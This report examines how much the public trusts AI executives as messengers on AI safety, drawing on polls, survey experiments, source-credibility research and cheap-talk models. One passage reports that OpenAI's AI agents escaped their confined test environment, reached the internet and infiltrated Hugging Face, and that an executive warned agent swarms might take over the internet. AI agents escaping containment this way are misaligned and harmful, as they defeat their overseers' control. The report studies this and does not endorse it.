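# AI Executives as Messengers on AI Safety: Public Trust, Party and the Effect of Endorsing Regulation

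## What AI executives have said about risk and regulation

A small group of companies, most of them American, builds the most advanced AI systems. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. In this report, "AI executives" are the chief executives and other senior leaders who speak publicly for such companies. Since 2023, AI executives have told legislators and the public that the technology could do great harm. Some have said it could end human life, and several have asked governments to regulate it.

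Some AI executives publicly warn about the technology they sell, which is already unpopular. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, cited in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, only 26% viewed AI positively. Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. Yet Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had warned that AI could eliminate large numbers of white-collar jobs, and Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, had said on television that it would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated, mostly Democratic voters. Perhaps these warnings impress investors, who may take them as a sign of how powerful the product is, or perhaps the executives simply believe what they say.

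Whether the public trusts AI executives is a separate question from whether it has good reason to. Researchers can measure trust by surveying people. Judging whether it is deserved means examining what an executive knows, what he or she stands to gain, and whether the company has kept its word before. The public may disbelieve a sound warning, or trust a fluent speaker more than the company's record justifies. A poll finding that nine in ten Americans distrusted Amodei would be no evidence either way on whether his account of the risks is correct.

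How much to trust executives also depends on the subject. They see test results that outsiders do not, which is a reason to listen to them about what a model can do, but a much weaker reason to believe them about what their company will do next or which law would be best for everyone else.

### Four kinds of statement

Executives say quite different things under the heading of safety, and some of those things cost far more to say than others.

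A warning about what AI might do doesn't commit the executive who gives it to anything, and only events can prove it right or wrong. An executive who calls for regulation in general terms is asking governments to act but leaving others to write the law, so a senator cannot tell which provisions the executive would accept.

An executive who supports a named bill takes a much more definite position than one who calls for regulation in general, because a bill has thresholds, duties and penalties that anyone can read, and its opponents will remember who backed it. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists three bills that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He describes them as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Anthropic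 released its own legislative proposal with the essay, and it goes further than these bills. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a model that failed. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. The proposal is much more specific than a general call for regulation, but it is still not a bill that a legislature can pass or reject.

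The last kind of statement is a promise about the company's own conduct. The company can keep it without new legislation, and outsiders can check it if it includes a date or a measurable target.

In research on public opinion, an endorsement is a public statement of support for a law, a type of regulation or a slowdown. The term covers both general calls for such measures and support for a named bill. Warnings and promises are not endorsements, so evidence about how people respond to endorsements may not apply to them.

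### The statements, 2023 to 2026

On May 16, 2023, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said OpenAI was founded on the belief that safe AI offers "tremendous possibilities for humanity." He also acknowledged that people were anxious about how AI could change their lives, and added, "We are too." The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reports that he proposed a new U.S. or global agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. According to a summary of the hearing by the law firm Pillsbury, senators from both parties supported the idea of a federal AI agency. GeekWire (2023) noted that Altman wanted the oversight to fall mainly on the few companies able to train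 the largest models, including OpenAI. He described the type of law he wanted in general terms and left the drafting to Congress.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning. The statement warned of a risk but proposed no policy. Its effect is also hard to attribute to the executives, because the readers it persuaded may have been responding to the academics.

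Altman's emphasis had changed by May 8, 2025, when he returned to the Senate for a hearing about competition with China. He stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025). The two appearances can be reconciled, since a person can want licenses for a handful of companies and still dislike badly made rules. But someone who had heard both would have had trouble saying which law Altman wanted, which is the weakness of calling for regulation only in general terms.

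The best-known warnings of 2025 concerned jobs. In May, Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reports both this warning and a later prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that the technology would automate most white-collar tasks within a year to 18 months. Unlike warnings of extinction, these forecasts concern listeners' own income and can be checked fairly soon. They also drew criticism from inside the industry. In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called some of the talk "not necessarily responsible" and complained of extreme predictions that had not come true. Amodei writes in the policy essay that he spoke out to give governments and employers time to adapt.

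The warnings grew longer and more urgent through 2026. On January 26 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology," a 20,000-word essay on the risks. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) found its remedies more worth reading than its warnings. In early June Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work, and in late July Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports both statements and a petition in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, asked the U.S. government to help pace the automation of AI research.

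By September, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) broke out of their confined environment during testing, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives." Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown across the industry.

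That essay contains three of the four kinds of statement. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might take over the entire internet. He called in general terms for democratic governments and companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever its rivals did. He said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting third parties confirm it, not halting training. He also explained that he had changed his mind since 2023, when a pause made little sense to him because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

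Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds competing models, wrote "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, then asked for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya answered that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. President Trump said the next day that "very negative forces" were warning of dangers that would not happen.

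Some AI executives reject the warnings. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that many AI companies use to train their models. In a CBS News interview, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. He put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, preferred existing laws to new ones written for AI. He said that the executives who issue the warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Only weeks earlier, Huang had taken a softer position, advising labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says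 0%*. Because executives now publicly disagree about the risk, a poll question about "AI company leaders" as a group covers people with opposing views.

Huang and Amodei were at the White House on September 29, along with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Six companies signed an accord with the president that day. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

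The most recent statements came on November 30, within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a general pacing of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without human involvement). He also made new promises. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. Because both promises include a number, outsiders with enough access can check whether the company keeps them.

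In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. They suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without those details, it is hard to say what OpenAI would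 have to do to break its word, and the proposal is closer to a general call than to a promise, addressed this time to competitors as well as governments.

### Polls, survey experiments and percentage points

Polls report how many people gave each answer, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that these statements changed public opinion. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll that the Associated Press and the research organization NORC released in early October, a few weeks after the calls for a slowdown. Sixty-four percent of U.S. adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast," compared with about half of Republicans.

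Those figures are good evidence of what Americans thought that autumn, but poor evidence of why they thought it. Amodei and Altman may have influenced some of the 64%, but the public had also just heard about the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, and many people may have held the view for years. Comparing respondents who had heard of the slowdown calls with those who had not would be of limited help, because people who follow AI news also differ from other people in other ways.

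A survey experiment gets around this by assigning messages at random. Suppose that 2,000 people read a description of a law that requires safety tests for AI models. For a random half, the description adds that the head of a large AI company supports the law. Because the split is random, the two halves should be similar in party, age and prior opinion, apart from chance differences. If 64% of those who read about the endorsement favor the law, compared with 60% of the others, the best estimate is that the endorsement raised support by four percentage points. (Relative to the original 60%, that is an increase of nearly 7%.) A researcher can also vary the messenger, meaning the person or body that the audience believes the message comes from, and keep every other word the same. An ordinary poll cannot separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the message.

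Detecting a small effect requires a large sample. With 1,000 people in each half, the standard error of the difference is √(0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36/1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 4.3 points. The four-point effect in the example could therefore be zero or as large as eight points. Comparisons between parties are less precise. If half of the sample were Democrats and half Republicans, the margin of error on the difference between the endorsement's effects on the two parties would be about 8.5 points. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. An endorsement that gained six points among Democrats and lost six among Republicans would have an average effect of zero in that sample.

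Even a large, careful experiment measures how people respond to one message that they read once, usually without a rebuttal. People rarely encounter messages this way outside experiments. An American who heard Amodei call for a slowdown on September 12 could hear the president dismiss such fears the next day and, within the week, hear Huang say the risk was zero.

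## How much the public trusts AI executives compared with other messengers

Some people already have an opinion of an executive who warns about AI, or of the executive's company, but many don't. In American polls, more people distrust AI executives than trust them, and university researchers are trusted far more than executives. The size of that gap depends heavily on the question asked.

### Nine executives, rated by young adults

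The most detailed ratings of individual executives come from Americans aged 18 to 34. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey in which young adults rated nine technology leaders. The sample was 1,088 (Lahiri, *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, 2026), and the question was "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, 2026). TechSpot lists the share who said they trusted each leader.

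| Executive | Company | Share who trust him |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceXAI | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | between 26% and 29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir (chairman) | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

TechSpot gives Huang's rank but no exact figure. If the sample was random, each figure has a margin of error of between two and three percentage points. That margin is too wide to rank Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg against each other, but sampling error probably doesn't explain Altman's seven-point lead over Amodei.

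Amodei scored below Zuckerberg in the CNBC poll, although he had published a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI in January and Anthropic had called for a slowdown in June. Zuckerberg published a manifesto in August disputing the idea that AI will eliminate most jobs. The gap in their ratings doesn't show that warnings reduced trust in Amodei, because the two men also differ in fame, business and much else. The ratings also cannot reflect Amodei's September essay, because CNBC published the poll a month before it.

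A few days after the poll came out, Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (Common Dreams, 2026). He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over," and that the causes go back decades. He thought no public relations campaign would fix this, but that actually curing cancer might help.

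These ratings probably understate trust among American adults as a whole. The research company Morning Consult polls Americans daily about AI brands, and *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) breaks down the results for March and April 2026 by generation. Averaged over leading AI brands, net trust (the percentage of people who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it) was about 12 among all adults. It was only 4 among Generation Z, the lowest of any generation, and 18 among millennials, the highest. CNBC's sample includes both generations but nobody older, so its figures may be somewhat low for the country, though nobody can say by how much. Lahiri's article omits the age limit and sets CNBC's results beside a poll of all adults, so readers may mistake them for national results.

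### What "don't know" does to the ratings

Many Americans have never heard of Anthropic, let alone its chief executive. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies on a list they had heard of. At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Microsoft and Meta, compared with 74% for OpenAI, 54% for Nvidia, 47% for Anthropic and 15% for xAI, Musk's AI company. Fewer than 2% claimed to have heard of Moros, a fictional company on the list, so most respondents seem to have answered honestly.

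Some people asked by a pollster whether Amodei will act responsibly may never have heard of him. CNBC's published results leave no room for "don't know" answers, because the "trust" and "don't trust" shares add up to 100% for Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Thiel and Karp. Either respondents had no such option, or CNBC dropped those answers before calculating the percentages.

If respondents had to choose, those who didn't recognize an executive would tend to answer "don't trust," because people rarely vouch for someone they don't know. If half of the sample recognized Amodei, 95% recognized Zuckerberg, and everyone else answered "don't trust," then Amodei's 24% trust rating would be 48% among people who knew who he was, and Zuckerberg's 29% would be about 31%. These recognition rates are invented, and the real distortion may be smaller because younger people know AI companies better than older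 people do. If CNBC instead dropped the "don't know" answers, there would be no such distortion, and Amodei's low rating would come from people with an opinion of him.

Low recognition can't explain all of the distrust. Nearly every young American has heard of Musk and Zuckerberg, and about seven in ten do not trust either of them. The ranking of the less famous executives is doubtful, though.

Morning Consult does offer a "don't know / no opinion" answer, and its results look quite different. It asks whether people trust a brand to do the right thing "a lot," "some," "not much" or "not at all." In March and April 2026, 17% of American adults trusted Anthropic a lot or some, 9% trusted it not much or not at all, and 73% had no opinion. For OpenAI, 32% expressed trust, 23% expressed distrust and 44% had no opinion. A journalist could accurately write either that only about one American in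 six trusts Anthropic or that people who trust it outnumber those who distrust it by almost two to one. Among people with an opinion, about 65% trusted Anthropic and 58% trusted OpenAI. Young adults ranked the two companies' chief executives in the opposite order.

Leaving out people with no opinion can also make a company look worse. About 11% of all adults distrusted xAI, compared with 37% of those who had heard of it. By the second measure, xAI was the fifth most distrusted of the roughly 3,200 brands that Morning Consult tracks in the United States.

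Interviews are consistent with the "no opinion" figures. *Focus Poll*, by Slingshot Strategies, reports on 1,087 American adults who answered open-ended questions aloud in March and April 2026. Most had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Musk was an exception. Respondents had strong feelings about him, both positive and negative, and those feelings shaped their opinions of his chatbot, Grok, more than the product itself did. So trust in an executive can carry over to a company, but only when people know who the executive is. When a newspaper quotes "Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei," a large share of readers can judge him only by his job title.

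### Executives compared with other messengers

On AI safety in particular, the most useful ranking comes from an organization with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI. It published a survey of 2,000 American adults that the firm Bryson Gillette carried out from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) ranks the sources that people would most trust for guidance on AI safety:

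1. AI researchers at universities
2. International bodies
3. AI researchers at nonprofits
4. Independent technology journalists

The institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 69% of respondents trusted researchers or international bodies. AI companies and their leaders scored significantly lower, and one in five respondents trusted no one.

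The institute's views are a reason for some caution. In its summary, the institute accuses leading AI companies of racing toward superhuman AI while many of them "actively hamper efforts to create any meaningful guardrails." Respondents read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI that mentioned both the benefits supporters expect and critics' warnings of significant or extreme risks. These descriptions could have made people warier of companies in any later question, but it is harder to see why they would have raised university researchers above journalists. The ranking is therefore more believable than the exact percentages, although one of the answers, "AI company executives and engineers," combines two groups that people may regard very differently.

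Not everyone ranks them this way. Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about current AI systems. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted AI researchers at universities and nonprofits. Among the quarter with the highest scores, 26% trusted no one for guidance on AI safety, as did 35% of people who had never used AI and 30% of those who were very concerned about its long-term effects. An executive who warns about those effects is telling this last group something they already believe.

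The overall ranking also makes it more plausible that readers took the 2023 statement on extinction risk seriously more because academics signed it than because executives did.

Two other surveys also found that business leaders were not the messengers people trusted most, though neither asked specifically about AI executives. *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom* (Edelman, 2025) reports on a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, "someone like me" was twice as trusted as a chief executive or government leader to tell the truth about AI. The author runs the firm, which sells advice on winning trust, and makes the point in a passage on how employers should talk to their staff. In *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which draws on regular international surveys of about 1,000 people each, the nonprofit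 CIP found in 2025 that people trusted their chatbots more than every institution or group it asked about except public research institutions and family doctors.

The comparison with government is less settled. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California asked 2,980 Americans how much they trusted various institutions to act in society's best interest on the development of data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) report in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that 71% did not trust big tech companies "at all," the lowest point on the scale, compared with 59% for the national government.

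Morning Consult found the opposite order in May 2026, when it asked 1,048 adults who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. Net trust was −14 for AI companies, −18 for large tech companies and −28 for the federal government. News organizations scored −22, healthcare providers −1 and respondents themselves +16.

Both results can be right. Disputes over data centers are between companies and the communities where they build, and a person who fears higher electricity bills may see the government as a possible referee. In a question about who can be trusted to *use* AI, the government is another powerful user, with police forces and surveillance systems. Neither survey measured whether people would believe an official or an executive who said a new model was dangerous. People may also want an institution they distrust to set the rules. In the CNBC survey, 40% of young adults said the federal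 government must set rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body and only 8% wanted no regulation. The Future of Life Institute's respondents favored international scientific organizations and national regulators to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, with independent scientific organizations third and the companies fourth.

### Trusting a product, a company or a person

Americans trust the best-known AI product more than the company that makes it. In the spring of 2026, Morning Consult put net trust in ChatGPT at +18, compared with +9 for OpenAI. CIP found a similar gap internationally, although its two questions were worded differently. It asked whether people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests and whether they trusted AI companies "to do what is right."

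One possible explanation is that users judge a product by whether it works. People can see that a chatbot fixed a spreadsheet, but they have no comparable experience of OpenAI's board or its chief executive. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 about generative AI. Some 49% at least somewhat agreed that such systems can produce reliable content. Only 29% agreed that companies had designed the same systems to operate in the public's best interest, and 25% agreed that the systems are transparent about how they produce content.

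Questions about leaders produce even lower figures. In Morning Consult's May survey, 12% of adults agreed that the leaders of American AI companies "are generally credible and trustworthy." Not all of the other 88% expressed distrust. In the same survey, 28% agreed that the companies "are run by people who are not trustworthy," so at least 60% agreed with neither statement.

Most people endorsed neither description of the companies' candor: 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and 33% agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk. The 33% figure is surprisingly high after three years of public warnings from chief executives.

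Trust also depends on what executives are being trusted to do. In July 2023, two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, 82% of the 1,001 people YouGov polled said they did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). A smaller share of young adults, 69%, distrusted Altman to act responsibly in 2026, but the difference does not show that trust recovered. The samples differ, and a person could think an executive fairly responsible and still not want him to write the rules for his own industry.

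Other pollsters ask about companies and offer degrees of confidence. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) asks about confidence in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly" and combines the answers "not too much" and "no confidence." The Future of Life Institute cites an earlier Pew report in which 59% of adults had little or no confidence in the companies. A respondent with "some" confidence would fall outside that 59%, but might well have answered "don't trust" if CNBC had offered only two choices. Averages also hide differences between groups and years. Axios (2026) reports that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies, and Gallup (2026) finds Americans less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

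None of these questions separates trust in an executive's warnings from trust in his reassurances, which limits what they can show about how the public will respond to a safety warning. Someone who thinks Altman will behave irresponsibly could easily believe him when he says that AI is dangerous, and distrust of the company might make the danger more plausible. The same person might reject his assurance that OpenAI has the danger under control. The Future of Life Institute's question about guidance on AI safety comes closest to measuring trust in warnings, but "guidance" could mean a warning, a reassurance or advice about which law to pass.

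### Countries where trust is higher

Many other countries do not share Americans' distrust. Morning Consult asks about ChatGPT in 28 countries, and net trust in April 2026 ranged from +80 in Nigeria to +3 in Canada. India scored +73, Brazil +56, Germany +22 and the United States +18. Only six countries scored lower than the United States, including Britain, Australia and Canada. The four English-speaking countries that Laughlin groups together averaged just under +10, about 30 points below the average elsewhere.

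Edelman found a similar divide in attitudes to the technology itself. In China, 54% of people embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it, while in the United States 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of these companies, although YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

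None of this shows that Indians or Brazilians trust Sam Altman. Americans rate ChatGPT well above OpenAI, and that gap could be just as wide in other countries, or wider where fewer people know who makes ChatGPT. The samples are also a problem. In *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford University's research institute HAI warns that another international online survey reached a disproportionately urban and educated group in Nigeria, and such people may be more familiar with AI than other Nigerians.

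Trust in government varies between countries as well. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The global average was 54%, and the share in Singapore was 81%. Someone who doubts an AI executive's word is therefore more likely to have a trusted regulator to turn to in Singapore than in the United States.

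## How listeners judge a speaker's motive

Someone who distrusts AI executives in general still has to decide whether to believe a particular warning. Dario Amodei has inside knowledge of Anthropic's models, but his company could gain or lose a lot of money depending on how people respond to what he says. Psychologists have studied since at least the 1950s how listeners judge speakers in this position, and economists have worked out how a rational listener would judge them.

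### Expertise and trustworthiness

According to a social psychology textbook from Macmillan, a credible speaker is both expert and trustworthy, which means the speaker knows the truth and is willing to tell it. Many people would accept that AI executives are experts but would not trust them to tell the truth.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how much an article's named source matters. They gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine. Some students read a submarine article under the name of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the atomic bomb laboratory, while others read the identical article under the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a questionnaire five days earlier,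 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

When an article carried a trusted name, the share of readings that moved the student's opinion toward its conclusion exceeded the share that moved it away by 23 percentage points. With a distrusted name, the difference was 6.6 points. For the submarine article alone, it was 36 points with Oppenheimer's name and zero with *Pravda*'s. The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% of the quiz questions correctly for trusted sources and 82% for distrusted ones, but they were less willing to believe the distrusted articles.

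Four weeks later the gap had closed, with net opinion change down to about 12% for the trusted names and up to about 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered much of the content but no longer connected it with the source that had made them reject it, a pattern psychologists call the sleeper effect. They did not expect it when a speaker is so closely linked to a position that the topic brings the speaker to mind. That may be true of Elon Musk but is less likely to be true of Amodei, who is less famous, so some people who scoff at Amodei's warnings may later come to partly believe them. However, this is a large extrapolation from a study of 61 students.

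The experiment also leaves two gaps that matter for AI executives. Oppenheimer was both more expert and more trusted than *Pravda*, so the results can't show which quality made him more persuasive. Also, every article the students read had a name on it. Hovland and Weiss suspected that distrusted names had made the articles less persuasive, but they acknowledged that only a neutral comparison could rule out the possibility that trusted names had made them more persuasive instead. If an executive's name makes a warning less persuasive, he would do better to let someone else give it.

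*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of experiments, found that highly credible sources were generally more persuasive than less credible ones, but that credibility was a liability under some conditions.

### Speaking against one's own interest

A distrusted speaker can still be persuasive if he argues for something that seems to hurt him. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams presented students with an argument about the power of courts and prosecutors, varying which side it took and whether the speaker was a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*. A criminal who wants lighter sentences may be looking after himself, but he has no obvious selfish reason to want heavier ones.

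*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken on what listeners suspect about a speaker's motives. Participants read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a pro-environment speech. Some participants learned that he had worked with industrial interests, others that he had worked with environmental ones. The researchers also varied the audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

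The lawyer was less persuasive when his background or his audience could explain his position. When he was a former ally of environmentalists and argued for the environment, participants thought he was sincere but doubted that he saw the issue accurately, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. When he told an environmentalist audience what it wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere, which she calls a reporting bias. He was more persuasive when he contradicted the position people expected from his background or audience, because the facts then seemed the most likely reason for his position.

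People suspect AI executives of both biased judgment and dishonesty. One critic may think that Amodei believes his warnings but has spent too many years among people who share his views. Another may think that he exaggerates because it is good for business. Evidence that he is sincere would answer only the second critic.

It is also unclear whether a warning about AI goes against an executive's interest. The mayoral candidate spoke to one audience, but an online essay reaches customers, investors, legislators and job applicants at once. The same sentence may frighten customers and excite investors. Axios makes this point about the warnings of early 2026, noting that Anthropic had raised $30 billion that February at a valuation of $380 billion. Readers will take the warning as an admission if they picture a worried customer and as a boast if they picture an investor.

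Even a clear statement against interest may not convince listeners. Wood lists several experiments in which people found speakers who defied expectations more honest, impartial and persuasive, but she notes that other researchers did not find the predicted effect. She also suggests that a claim very far from a listener's own opinion may seem biased whoever makes it. Someone who finds the idea of human extinction by AI absurd may be more likely to think the executive is strange than to believe the warning.

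### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that a speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener cannot check. Such claims can still inform the listener. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver who then makes a decision that affects them both. They showed that the sender will reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, he can tell the receiver more when the two want similar things.

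Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and an executive knows the value but legislators do not. The legislators want rules as strict as the danger warrants, so a danger of 0.5 calls for a strictness of 0.5. The executive always wants rules that are stricter by 0.1, perhaps because they would hamper his competitors. If the legislators believed his exact figures, he would overstate the danger by 0.1. They would learn to subtract 0.1, he would add more, and before long they could learn nothing from his figures.

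The executive can still be believed if he sends one of two vague messages, "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. Legislators who hear "low" set the strictness at 0.15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" set it at 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the executive wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no preference between the messages. Below that point he prefers the result of saying "low," and above it he prefers that of saying "high." He therefore has no reason to lie, but the legislators learn much less than he knows. If he wanted rules stricter by 0.25 or more than the legislators do, they would learn nothing from him.

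Now suppose the executive wants rules *looser* by 0.1. The dividing line moves from 0.3 to 0.7, so he says "high" only when the danger is above 0.7. A warning from an executive who dislikes regulation is therefore more alarming than the same warning from one who would profit from regulation. The students who believed the criminal reasoned in much the same way.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, shows that a sender can reveal everything he knows if he and the receiver want the same thing, and nothing useful if one's gain is always the other's loss. AI executives and the public fall between these cases. Both would suffer in a catastrophe, but they may disagree about how much profit to give up to avoid one. The model also assumes that the legislators know which way the executive leans and how far, but people dispute this about Amodei and Sam Altman.

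Not everything an executive says is cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum. At the other end, the listener can verify whatever the speaker discloses, so the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. An executive's account of a safety test moves toward that end if outside evaluators can inspect the results, unlike a forecast about 2030, which no one can inspect.

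A speaker can also back up his words with a costly signal, a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would be unwilling to make. A million-dollar donation to safety research is a weak signal from a company worth $380 billion, because a cynical company that rich might make it too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the better example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. An employee who didn't believe his own warnings would probably have signed. For a chief executive, the nearest equivalent is to delay a profitable product.

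### The same words, different conclusions

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a listener's view of motive should matter. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that some danger from AI is real. She believes that an executive would warn about it with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not, because warnings can also pay. After she hears the warning, her estimate should be

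(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66, or about 36%.

The warning has barely changed the listener's mind because the executive would have said much the same thing whether or not the danger was real. She doesn't have to think he is lying. The table compares his warning with one from a scientist who has less to gain, and with a costly act such as giving up a fortune. All the probabilities are invented.

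| Evidence | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Belief afterward (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36% |
| Scientist's warning | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% |
| Costly act | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% |

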